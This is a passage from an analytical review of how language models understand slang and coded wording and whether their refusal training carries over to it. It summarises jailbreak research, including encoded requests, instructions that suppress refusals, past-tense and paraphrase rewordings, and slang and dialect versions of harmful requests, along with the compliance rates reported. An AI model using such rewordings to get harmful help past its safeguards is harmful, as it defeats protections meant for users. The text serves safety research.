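To measure how changes in wording affect detection and restoration, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19 and changed between one and five words in each. They used seven methods, including abbreviations, emojis and code words, to produce 700 messages. They then had seven language models classify each message as misinformation or not and, in a separate test, restore the changed words. In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, detection fell significantly as the number of changed words rose. Restoration fell significantly in 33.

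With code words, the models stopped understanding the replaced words before they stopped detecting the misinformation. They could no longer restore most of the words after about one replacement (between 0.5 and 1.2, depending on the model), but they did not miss most of the misinformation until there were between 1.7 and 3.7 replacements. This is possible because the unchanged words can still reveal that a claim is false. Another method reversed the order in four of the seven models, which missed most of the misinformation while they could still restore most of the changed words.

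The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Each curve rests on six points, and some of the curves fit the data worse than a flat line would. The restoration test was also strict, since a reader can follow a sentence without recovering every word. Majority understandable modulation is defined in terms of understanding, but the value that Fillies and colleagues plot under that name for code words is the point at which most models stop detecting. Above all, the experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure how many readers would have understood.

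### Does algospeak have to be widely legible?

Fillies and colleagues hold that algospeak, unlike argot, is meant for a broad audience. This fits the TikTok creators, who wanted viewers to find their videos and so needed terms that viewers could guess.

Even on TikTok, some substitutes confuse outsiders. The American actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment on a post about "mascara", not knowing that the writer meant sexual abuse, and later apologised. Most altered hashtags on Instagram were easy to read, but they could still be hard for outsiders to find, because searching for a tag requires its exact spelling. On Roblox, a reworded message often needs to make sense only to the other players in the conversation, who have just read the lines before it.

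So algospeak has to be widely understood only if the writer wants a wide audience. The formula allows for this because U depends on which readers one counts, and an argot's readers are few and share a lot of background. Algospeak and argot can also overlap, since a group may adopt a spelling to avoid a filter and keep it as a sign of membership. That would fit one of the explanations for the newcomers on Instagram.

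### From posts to chat models

People probably use some of this vocabulary with chatbots too. Someone who writes "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" on TikTok may use the same word out of habit when telling a chatbot about a crisis, without trying to hide anything.

People who do want to get around a safeguard can work by trial and error, as the Roblox players did. They know at once that a wording has failed when the chatbot refuses. But conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so users can't copy a successful wording from each other within the service, as they can with a hashtag. They would have to share it somewhere else, where the developer might find it too.

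The largest difference between a platform and a chatbot is that the chatbot must understand a request to help with it, whereas the platform only has to let a post through to human readers who understand it. A private code between two friends is therefore of little use with a chatbot unless the conversation makes its meaning clear. Algospeak that has been public for years is more of a concern, for the same reason that familiar slang is.

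Mismatched generalisation could then let a disguised request through. In the COVID-19 experiment, some models could similarly restore the changed words but missed the misinformation. However, they did the two tasks in separate tests, and labelling a false claim differs from refusing a harmful request, so the result shows only that a model might understand disguised wording and still miss the harm in it.

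## How well models understand slang and coded language

The chance that a model gives harmful help depends first on whether it understands the request. Its understanding of a slang or coded word depends on what it learned about the word in training and on the clues in the rest of the message. Scores on slang comprehension tests vary widely, largely because some tests provide a lot of context and others provide none.

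### Where a model's knowledge of slang comes from

A model learns slang during pretraining without being given definitions, because slang meanings sometimes help it predict the next token. After "she spilled the tea about", a friend's name is a likely continuation. A model that represented "tea" only as a drink would give that name too low a probability, and training would adjust the model to reduce the error. After enough such sentences, the model treats "tea" near "gossip" differently from "tea" near "milk".

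Some slang is too rare in the training data for models to learn it, even if it is older than the cutoff date. Words that people mostly say aloud, such as in a game's voice chat, leave little text behind, and web crawlers can't read private messages.

Slang dictionaries fill some of the gaps because they give a definition and an example together. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) tested whether four models had memorised example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, by asking them to pick the original sentence out of slightly altered copies. The estimated share memorised was 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3 32B. Yet all four scored about the same at defining the terms. Memorising slang sites may not help much, or the automatic scoring may have been too coarse to show the benefit.

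### What a sentence of context adds

That test used queer slang terms, many of which also have an everyday meaning. When Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary for their 118 terms, 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found used the word in an unrelated sense, such as "bear" for the animal. After removing these and any harmful or vulgar examples, they had 1,024 sentences covering 77 terms.

They asked for definitions with and without a sentence, and with and without telling the model that the term was queer slang. They then checked 200 definitions by hand, 50 for each row of this table.

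| Model and prompt | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, term alone | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with sentence and slang hint | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, term alone | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with sentence and slang hint | 90% | 10% | 0% |

When given only the term, the models tended to choose its everyday meaning, which is reasonable when nothing indicates slang. They also failed on rare coinages such as "lesbotorium", which neither model could define from the word alone, though both inferred its meaning from the sentence.

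The hand check can't separate the effect of the sentence from that of the hint, though the automatic scores suggest that either one helps. The sentences were also unusually informative, because people write slang dictionary examples to show what a word means, and ordinary messages often contain fewer clues.

A harder test is to use a word in a sense that cannot be in the training data. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues did this in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) by replacing the ambiguous words in 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, with the names of Pokémon. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had classified at least 90% of the original tweets correctly. After the swap, they recognised 59% of the opioid tweets on average, and about 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids.

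So brand-new slang reliably hides a topic only if the rest of the message contains few clues. A chatbot would probably do somewhat worse than this result, because the prompt told the models to look for opioid use, and recognising the topic of a tweet is easier than working out exactly what someone is asking for. But a chatbot often has a whole conversation to read rather than one tweet.

Models did well with established drug slang even when the drug sense was rare. Carpenter and colleagues collected 5,895 tweets containing a common English word that can also mean heroin, and only 28 of the tweets were about opioids. The four models each found between 23 and 27 of these and wrongly flagged between 5 and 45 others, most of which the human labeller had been unsure about. In a separate set of tweets, all four models classified one that mentioned a drug company differently from the labeller, and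 the researchers concluded after looking into it that the models were probably right.

Developers can also give a model the definition. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads across Reddit, gives a small model a comment, one slang term and its definition, and asks whether the comment uses the term in that sense. The model needs no prior knowledge of the word, but someone must first notice the word and define it. In a harder version, the model gets a forum's whole glossary and has to find the slang itself. Models sometimes report terms that are not in the comment, so the researchers remove those answers with a text search.

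### Producing a word and recognising it

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested seven small models on 377 slang phrases from Australian and Indian English. They blanked out each phrase in a sentence and asked the models to fill the gap, either freely or from four options. No model averaged above 0.13 accuracy when it had to produce the phrase, even with a hint that the answer was Australian or Indian slang. When the models had options, accuracy averaged 0.49, and the best result was 0.80, for a Qwen model on Indian English.

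One test item shows why the scores are so far apart. Models had to fill the gap after "i just got bitten by a", and the answer was "mossie", Australian slang for mosquito. In the free version, a model that wrote "dog" or "spider" would have produced a sensible sentence but scored zero, so this version makes models look worse than they are. In the multiple-choice version, the other options were "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A model could rule out the last two by grammar, without knowing any Australian slang.

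Guessing inflates the multiple-choice scores as well. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and otherwise picks one of the four options at random, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 0.49 corresponds to a k of 0.32, and 0.80 to a k of 0.73. Even these values are probably too high if grammar or topic ruled out some of the options.

When models wrote their own answers, their errors were often near misses. Native speakers examined 120 of the lowest-scoring answers from one model and judged 38 incoherent or unrelated to the sentence. Most of the rest kept some of the meaning or tone, such as "behemoth" for "absolute unit" (a very large person).

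Dilsiz and colleagues tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, three of them from 2018 and 2019, so their results may not support their description of slang as a blind spot even for state-of-the-art systems. The production scores are also of little use for judging safety, because a model only has to interpret a user's slang and can reply in standard English.

### Children's slang and the adults who moderate it

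Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, compared how well models, children and the adults who are supposed to protect them understand the children's slang. Manisha Mehta, who led the data collection, was a middle-school pupil in California. The researchers gathered 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, with help from 24 children aged 11 to 14. They tested the children, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four models on what each expression meant, how its meaning changed between settings, and how someone could use it to do harm.

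| Group | Meaning | Context | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the adults, and three of the four did better than the moderators on context. Both adults and models scored far lower on harmful use than on meaning. For example, "let him cook" can praise a skilled player or mock a bad one, so someone can know the phrase and still not see that a child is being bullied with it. When asked about different kinds of risk, the models identified 66% to 76% of open attacks but only 38% to 49% of those hidden behind friendly or joking wording.

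The children's lead comes partly from the test's design. The researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that children had approved, so the children were almost certain to do well. The children also saw screenshots and imagined conversations, whereas the models received each expression with no conversation around it. This puts the models at a serious disadvantage when the harm depends on who says "let him cook" to whom.

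The samples were also small, with only 12 moderators. A score near 64% on 100 expressions has a margin of error of about nine points, so the ranking of the models deserves little weight, although Mehta and Giunchiglia report statistically significant differences between them.

The models tested are now old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and the paper does not say which versions of Claude and Gemini it tested. The results for queer slang suggest that newer models would do better, at least when they see an expression used in a sentence. But a retest on the same 100 expressions would mainly show how well models understand slang from 2024 and 2025, which people have since had more time to write about and explain. To measure how well models understand what children say now, researchers would have to collect new expressions for each test. Parents in the study recognised only 31% of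 the expressions less than three months old.

### Does a list of disguises help a model spot them?

A moderation system that knows how people usually make coded words may not need to know each one in advance. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded expressions into 11 classes by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it, regardless of topic or motive. Some classes change a word's form through altered spelling, similar sounds ("panini" for "pandemic"), abbreviation, systematic encoding or newly built words. Others keep the form and give an existing word or sign a new meaning, use a nickname for a person or company, describe something indirectly, or use a metaphor. The last two classes cover emoji and other symbols, and switches to another language or script.

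Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found a coded expression in 44.8% of them. Three models then judged the same posts with the new taxonomy, one of four older taxonomies, or no taxonomy in the prompt.

| Model | No taxonomy | Best older taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

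The new taxonomy improved accuracy for all three models, though by only one point for Claude. Two of the older taxonomies made all three less accurate than they were with no taxonomy, perhaps because a model with an incomplete list gives less weight to anything that isn't on it.

The researchers who designed the taxonomy also prepared the test posts, which could have biased the comparison in its favour. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on 800 Chinese reviews that another team had collected and labelled. The gains over using no taxonomy were larger there, at 8 to 12 points, although nobody had adapted the taxonomy to Chinese.

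Using the new taxonomy also produces more false flags. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 caught about 60% of the coded posts without a taxonomy and 77% with the new one, while the share of ordinary posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to 10%. If only 1 in 100 posts on a platform were coded, then out of 10,000 posts, the prompt with the new taxonomy would catch 77 of the 100 coded ones and wrongly flag about 950 ordinary ones. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend it for a first screening, not for automatic removal. A coded post may also be harmless, so someone still has to judge its content.

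### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a word or phrase that sounds ordinary to the public but carries a second meaning for insiders. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush used the phrase "wonder-working power". Most listeners could take this as a figure of speech, but many evangelical Christians would have recognised it from a hymn.

In the new taxonomy, dog whistles are closest to the class of existing words or signs that take on a new meaning. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 71% of posts containing this kind of code and 94% of posts with altered spelling. Without a taxonomy, it found 56% and 80%. The gap is unsurprising, since an odd spelling is easier to notice than a familiar word with a new meaning. The class covers more than dog whistles, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well the model finds them.

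Context probably helps less with dog whistles than it did with the Pokémon names. In the altered tweets, the Pokémon name usually made no sense if taken literally, and the rest of the sentence suggested another meaning. A good dog whistle makes sense in the sentence with either its ordinary or its coded meaning. The evidence for the coded meaning is often outside the message, in who is speaking, who is listening and what the speaker has said before. A system that flags the phrase alone will also flag people who intend only the ordinary meaning, such as a churchgoer quoting the hymn.

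Dog whistles, like other private codes, are mostly a problem for moderation, because a chatbot that understands only the ordinary meaning of a term will answer as if the user meant that.

### Missed warnings in plain English

Safety systems can also miss a danger described in plain words. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who have linked an account to their child's are supposed to receive an alert when the child's conversations suggest a serious risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these alerts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American campaign group for children's online safety.

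Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, but no alert arrived. The testers had used two other accounts for weeks. Child psychiatrists judged 792 prompts from those accounts serious enough to call for crisis resources, and the accounts produced four alerts. Two came within an hour of the first serious disclosure, one came after three hours, and one came after three days.

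OpenAI told NPR, for *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), that linking takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. The test doesn't establish this, because the accounts with a history had also been linked for longer and had sent far more prompts. But the accounts past the waiting period show that an explicit disclosure does not always trigger an alert.

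The chat model itself often recognised the danger. In the 201 cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that a reply should point to help, it named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource 74% of the time, and it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time. A missing alert is therefore poor evidence that the model did not understand the message. Slang is a likely cause of a missing alert only if the same message in plain words, sent from a similar account, does trigger one.

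## Why refusal training stays tied to the form of its examples

A model that understands a harmful request in slang will refuse it only if its safety training carries over to that wording. Most experiments on this use artificial respellings or ordinary paraphrases, because researchers can produce these in large numbers and control which ones a model sees in training. The results therefore show how refusal carries over from one form of language to another, but provide little evidence about slang.

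### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of mismatched generalisation, which it attributed to pretraining using a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does.

Wei and colleagues also proposed a different cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers added instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% without the instructions. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it complied with none. Slang doesn't create this conflict by itself, so mismatched generalisation is more relevant here, but a user can combine attacks that exploit both causes.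 The most effective combination raised compliance to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3.

To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers put the same 32 requests into a standard computer encoding and asked for replies in that encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with only 3%. In 91% of cases it neither refused nor answered the request, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

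Most of the effect disappeared when only the request was encoded and the reply was in plain English. GPT-4 then complied with three of the 32 requests, compared with one when both were in plain English. Claude complied with none. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening words of a model's reply influence whether it refuses. If so, slang may be less risky than the encoding results suggest, because a chatbot can answer slang in standard English.

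Wei and colleagues could not see OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety training data, so they had to assume that it contained few or no encoded requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

Retraining a model on the prompts that defeated it doesn't show which cause made them work. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the study, although several of them worked on GPT-4, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against them. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of such prompts to competing objectives, but training on examples seems to have stopped them too. Claude also refused a harmless question asked within the same role-play, so it may have learned to refuse the format rather than harmful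 requests.

A larger model isn't necessarily safer, because it can understand more kinds of input and its safety training has to cover them all. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a guard model can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't read, and the same would be true of a request in new slang it hadn't learned.

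### Training on one respelling and testing on others

In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) controlled which forms were used in a model's extra safety training. They devised eight respelling formats, each with a fixed rule for altering the letters in a sentence, and trained Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on one format at a time. Each training set had 300 harmful requests paired with refusals and 810 ordinary questions with answers, all in the same format. The ordinary questions were meant to discourage the model from refusing everything in that format. The researchers then tested each retrained model on all eight formats, and student annotators judged whether the replies were harmful.

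Compliance fell to 1–8% on the format used in training but was 23–75% on the others. A comparison with the same model before the extra training shows that Long and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that safety training is "highly format-specific".

| Format | Compliance before extra training | After training on this format | After training on one other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91–95% | 2% | 42–51% |
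| 2 | 66–70% | 2% | 26–37% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% | 28–40% |
| 4 | 83–84% | 3% | 23–29% |
| 5 | 74–79% | 6% | 41–51% |
| 6 | 51% | 8% | 47–53% |
| 7 | 55–60% | 2% | 65–72% |
| 8 | 22–25% | 1% | 68–75% |

The ranges before training cover two collections of harmful requests, and those in the last column cover the seven possible training formats. On formats 1 to 5, compliance fell by at least 23 percentage points even when the model had trained on a different format. Compliance barely changed on format 6 and rose on formats 7 and 8. Averaged over all eight formats, it fell from about 67% to 47%. So some refusal carried over to other formats, but much less than the model learned for the format it trained on.

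The ordinary questions may explain the increases, because they gave the model practice in answering altered text and could have improved its understanding of formats it had previously handled poorly. The annotators counted an irrelevant reply as non-compliance, so better understanding alone could raise the compliance rate. The practice may also have weakened the model's existing refusals, since Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) note that standard fine-tuning can do this.

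It made little difference which other format the model had trained on. Formats 2 and 3 follow nearly the same rule, and training on either one produced the lowest compliance on the other, but only by a few points.

Training on more formats did not work better than training on one. After training on formats 2 to 8 together, the model complied with 2% to 7% of requests in those formats and 76% of requests in format 1. That is lower than the original 91% to 95%, but higher than the 42% to 51% after training on a single other format. Format 1 was the only format the researchers left out of this combined training, so the result may not be typical.

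Small changes to a trained format also brought failures back. Long and colleagues trained the model on format 1, then tested four variants that kept the rule but used different characters. Compliance was 2% on format 1 and 75% to 98% on the variants. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which training on quite different formats roughly halved compliance on format 1. There are no figures for the variants before training, so it is unclear whether the training affected them.

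Besides changing the spelling, the prompts told the model to answer directly, in the same format and without refusing, which introduces competing objectives. The formats can still be compared because every prompt included these instructions. But the rates are a poor guide to what happens when someone simply spells unusually, since that person would probably get harmful help less often.

Larger models often complied with more of the harmful requests. On four established word games that alter spelling, compliance was 10% to 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 43% to 82% for the 70-billion version and 79% to 97% for GPT-4o. The smaller Llama model may have failed to understand many of the requests, as GPT-3.5 did with the encoding. There were exceptions, such as one of the games on which the largest Qwen model complied less often than the smallest.

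The retraining experiments used only one model and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer's full safety training uses far more data and may carry over better to new formats. Long and colleagues also made up their formats for the experiment, whereas slang appears in pretraining text and perhaps in some of the prompts developers use for safety training.

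### Rewording in ordinary English

Refusal can also fail when the spelling is normal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests into the past tense. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when the researchers could try 20 rewordings of each. Under a stricter judge, the last figure was 65%.

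They then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded requests paired with refusals, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on requests that were not in the training data.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Compliance with reworded requests | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

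The model easily learned to refuse harmful requests in the form missing from its training examples, but it also wrongly refused some harmless ones. Those harmless requests were on the same topics as the harmful ones, so wrongful refusals are probably more common in this test than in everyday use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the trade-off.

They suggest that refusal carries over between languages better than between tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, but has to represent past and present differently. If so, refusal should carry over to a dialect when the model represents a request in it much like the same request in standard English. The experiment did not test this explanation, though, and changing the tense can also change the purpose of a request, since a question about the past may come from someone interested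 in history.

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested a wider range of rewordings. They used language models to write about 1,000 natural-sounding questions related to each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o refused all the original requests but complied with at least one related question for 89 of them.

The 89% makes refusal look weaker than it was, because each request had so many chances to succeed. If every question has the same independent chance p of getting harmful help, then

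chance of at least one success in 1,000 = 1 − (1 − p)^1000

and a p of only 0.22% is enough to give 89%. The actual average was higher, at 36 successes per 1,000 questions, or 3.6%, but they were unevenly spread. For 8 of the 100 requests, at least 100 questions succeeded. The 89% is therefore relevant to someone who keeps trying, while the 3.6% is closer to the risk from a single rewording.

Some of these questions also differed from the original in content. The researchers had derived them from harmful answers, and found that details from an answer made compliance more likely. Simple paraphrases are a better test of wording alone. With 1,000 paraphrases of each request, GPT-4o complied with at least one paraphrase for 67 of the 100 requests, and with an average of 22 paraphrases per request.

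In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on the work, Addepalli (2025) said that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely". The figures support this, since GPT-4o refused or otherwise gave no harmful help with the vast majority of paraphrases. It did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with 29 of the original requests and an average of 264 paraphrases per 1,000. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that newer models had seen the original requests in safety training. If so, the training also protected them against most paraphrases.

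### Distance from the training examples

If refusal spreads only to similar prompts, it should weaken gradually as prompts become less like the training examples. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each one to refuse 47 harmful prompts and then tried 2,999 others, sampling ten replies to each. To measure how far a test prompt x was from the training set, they used

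distance(x) = the smallest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖ over all training prompts q

where φ(x) is a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal activations for the prompt. They took these activations from the model before the extra training. The table gives refusal rates for the measure that showed the strongest effect, with the last two columns estimated from a fitted curve.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Nearest prompts, after | Most distant prompts, after |
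|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

With two other ways of summarising the activations, the gap between near and distant prompts was smaller, at 22 to 41 percentage points. Distance matters, but the size of its effect depends on how one measures distance.

The high averages after training partly result from how the researchers chose the test prompts. They picked only 384 of the 2,999 prompts at random and chose most of the rest because they were close to the training examples. A random sample would probably have produced lower averages.

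The curves also show refusal rates after training, not how much training raised them. If a model already refused fewer of the distant prompts, some of the gap existed before training. Llama refused 22% of distant prompts after training, which is below its overall average before training, so it may have gained nothing there. Mistral refused 57%, far above its earlier average of 12%, which suggests that training had some effect even on distant prompts.

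The experiment also doesn't separate a prompt's form from its subject. Two prompts can be far apart because they are about different subjects, and 47 examples can't cover many of those. To learn how far refusal carries over to slang, researchers would need to test the same requests in slang and in standard English.

Wang and colleagues also modelled how limited carry-over affects a developer who tries to fix failures as testers find them. In their model, training on an example protects every prompt within a distance ε of it. In a simple case, the prompts are points on a circle with a circumference of 1. A tester has five evenly spaced prompts and sends one per round. The developer trains on each prompt and can also create one new example per round by moving an existing one a third of the way around the circle.

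A move of 1/3 puts the new example 1/15 away from the tester's prompt at 2/5. If ε is larger than 1/15, the new example protects that prompt before the tester sends it, and the developer can cover all five prompts in three rounds. If ε is smaller, the artificial examples don't help, and the developer has to wait for the tester to send all five. The same problem could arise with slang, although real prompts don't lie on a circle. Variations on known expressions help only if they are close enough to what people write, and a test that repeats the expressions used in training can't show whether they are.

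### Too few forms, surface cues or weak recognition

The simplest explanation for these failures is that safety training contains too few forms of language. A model trained on a narrow set of examples may overfit to them, which is how *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes mismatched generalisation. Adding the missing form sharply reduced compliance in both retraining experiments. But training on seven respelling formats protected the eighth no better than training on one did, which suggests that variety isn't all that matters. Alternatively, seven artificial formats may still be too few, or the ordinary questions may have offset the benefit.

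Addepalli and colleagues suspect instead that models rely too much on surface cues, such as particular words. That would explain why Claude refused a harmless question in a role-play. It also fits the finding that changing a request's tense worked less well for harassment and sexual content than for hacking and fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and sexual content contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes.

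Slang could remove such cues by replacing the words that usually go with a refusal. It could also add misleading ones, since harmless slang sometimes uses violent or sexual words. Lan and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every prompt with risky vocabulary may look robust when the test contains only harmful requests. Long and colleagues didn't report how often their retrained models refused harmless requests, so the models' 1% to 8% compliance doesn't show that they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the trained format. However, surface cues can't easily explain all the results, because a model that had learned only the look of one format should not have refused more often in five others.

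A model may also understand an unfamiliar wording well enough to answer but fail to recognise the harmful intent. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) offers some support for this from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared harmful prompts that the model had answered with others that had failed to get harmful help. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. They then trained the model so that the answered prompts produced features more like those of the failed ones. Compliance fell from 46% to 7%, while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

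This shows that internal differences between the two groups of prompts affect whether the model complies. It doesn't show that the model complied because it failed to recognize harm, since the features of a refused prompt may also include the decision to refuse. Some failures also happen when the model does recognize possible harm. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, summaries of the reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because the request was about the past.

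These explanations can all be true at once, since training on few forms does little to make a model learn more than surface cues. But they need different fixes. If the problem is too few forms, developers need refusal examples in more varieties of language. If the problem is surface cues, they also need harmless examples that contain the same words and spellings. If the problem is weak recognition, they need to teach the model that a slang request and its standard English equivalent mean the same thing.

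Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking a model to label slang requests as harmful or harmless, and separately sending it the same requests as a user would. If the model labels the harmful requests correctly but still helps with them, it can recognise the harm, at least when asked to check for it. If it helps with them and labels them harmless, but can translate them accurately into standard English, weak recognition of harm is the more likely cause.

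## Refusal of harmful requests written in English slang or dialect

Few studies have directly tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written in slang or dialect. Two studies, two years apart, used the same harmful requests on different models, and some of the models complied more often when the requests were in slang. Another study reports a "dialect jailbreak", but its requests were harmless.

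### Slang, dialect and jargon in 2024

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests that a developer might want a model to refuse, ten on each of 44 topics, each reworded in 20 ways. Six of the rewordings change the writing style, for example to slang, dialect or technical language. The rest use persuasion, ciphers or a language other than English. Eight models responded to every version. The table shows how often they complied with the original requests and how much four of the writing styles changed that rate, in percentage points.

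| Model | Original | Slang | Dialect | Technical terms | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +14 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +6 | +15 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +3 | +10 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 | +17 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −1 | +13 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | 0 | +16 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +12 | +8 | +1 |

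Slang raised compliance in four models, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The average change was about 1 point for slang, 5 points for dialect and 13.5 points for technical terms. In every model, technical terms raised compliance more than slang did. Informality therefore can't be the main reason rewording weakens refusal. Technical terms may replace the everyday words that usually appear in refused requests, or make the user sound like a professional with a good reason to ask.

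With 440 requests, a change of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Slang clearly raised compliance in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and clearly lowered it in Mistral 7B. Dialect clearly raised compliance in GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and OpenChat.

The three models that complied less in slang were all small, so they may have understood less of it. Mistral also complied with two thirds of the original requests, so its compliance rate had more room to fall than to rise. OpenChat doesn't fit this explanation, because it started from almost the same rate and complied more in dialect.

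GPT-4 wrote the slang and dialect versions after seeing a few examples. It could only use slang it knew, so the test gives no evidence about new words. Xie and colleagues treat dialect as a single category, "uncommon dialects", so the results don't apply to any particular dialect. GPT-4 may also have changed more than the style, for instance by making a request vaguer or more specific. The judge compared each reply with the original request, so a reply to a softened version should not have counted as compliance. But a rewording that made a request easier to answer could have raised the compliance rate even if the slang itself had no effect.

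### GPT-5.5 and other models in 2026

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for the same 20 rewordings on newer models. The table gives compliance rates for some of them.

| Model | Original requests | Average of six writing styles | Average of five persuasion styles | Worst single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
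| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | Slang, 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | Persuasion, 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | Persuasion, 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | Persuasion, 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% | Persuasion, 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | Persuasion, 94.4% |

GPT-5.5 complied with an average of 13.4% of requests across all 20 rewordings, compared with 17.0% of the originals. This average is misleading because nine of the rewordings are ciphers and translations, on which a model can score low without refusing. For ciphers, the scoring software decoded every reply, so a reply written in plain English became nonsense, which the judge counted as no help. Across the 11 writing and persuasion styles alone, the average was 18.3%, slightly above the rate for the originals.

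GPT-5.5 complied most often when requests were written in slang. It complied with about 40 more of the 440 requests in slang than in their original wording. Its compliance rate across the other five writing styles averaged 17.9%. Rewording in general therefore had little effect on this model, but slang had a larger one.

Picking the worst of 20 styles exaggerates its effect, since one of them will come out high by luck. A rough check is to compare the gap of 9.1 points with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

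standard error ≈ √(0.170 × 0.830 / 440 + 0.261 × 0.739 / 440) ≈ 2.8 points

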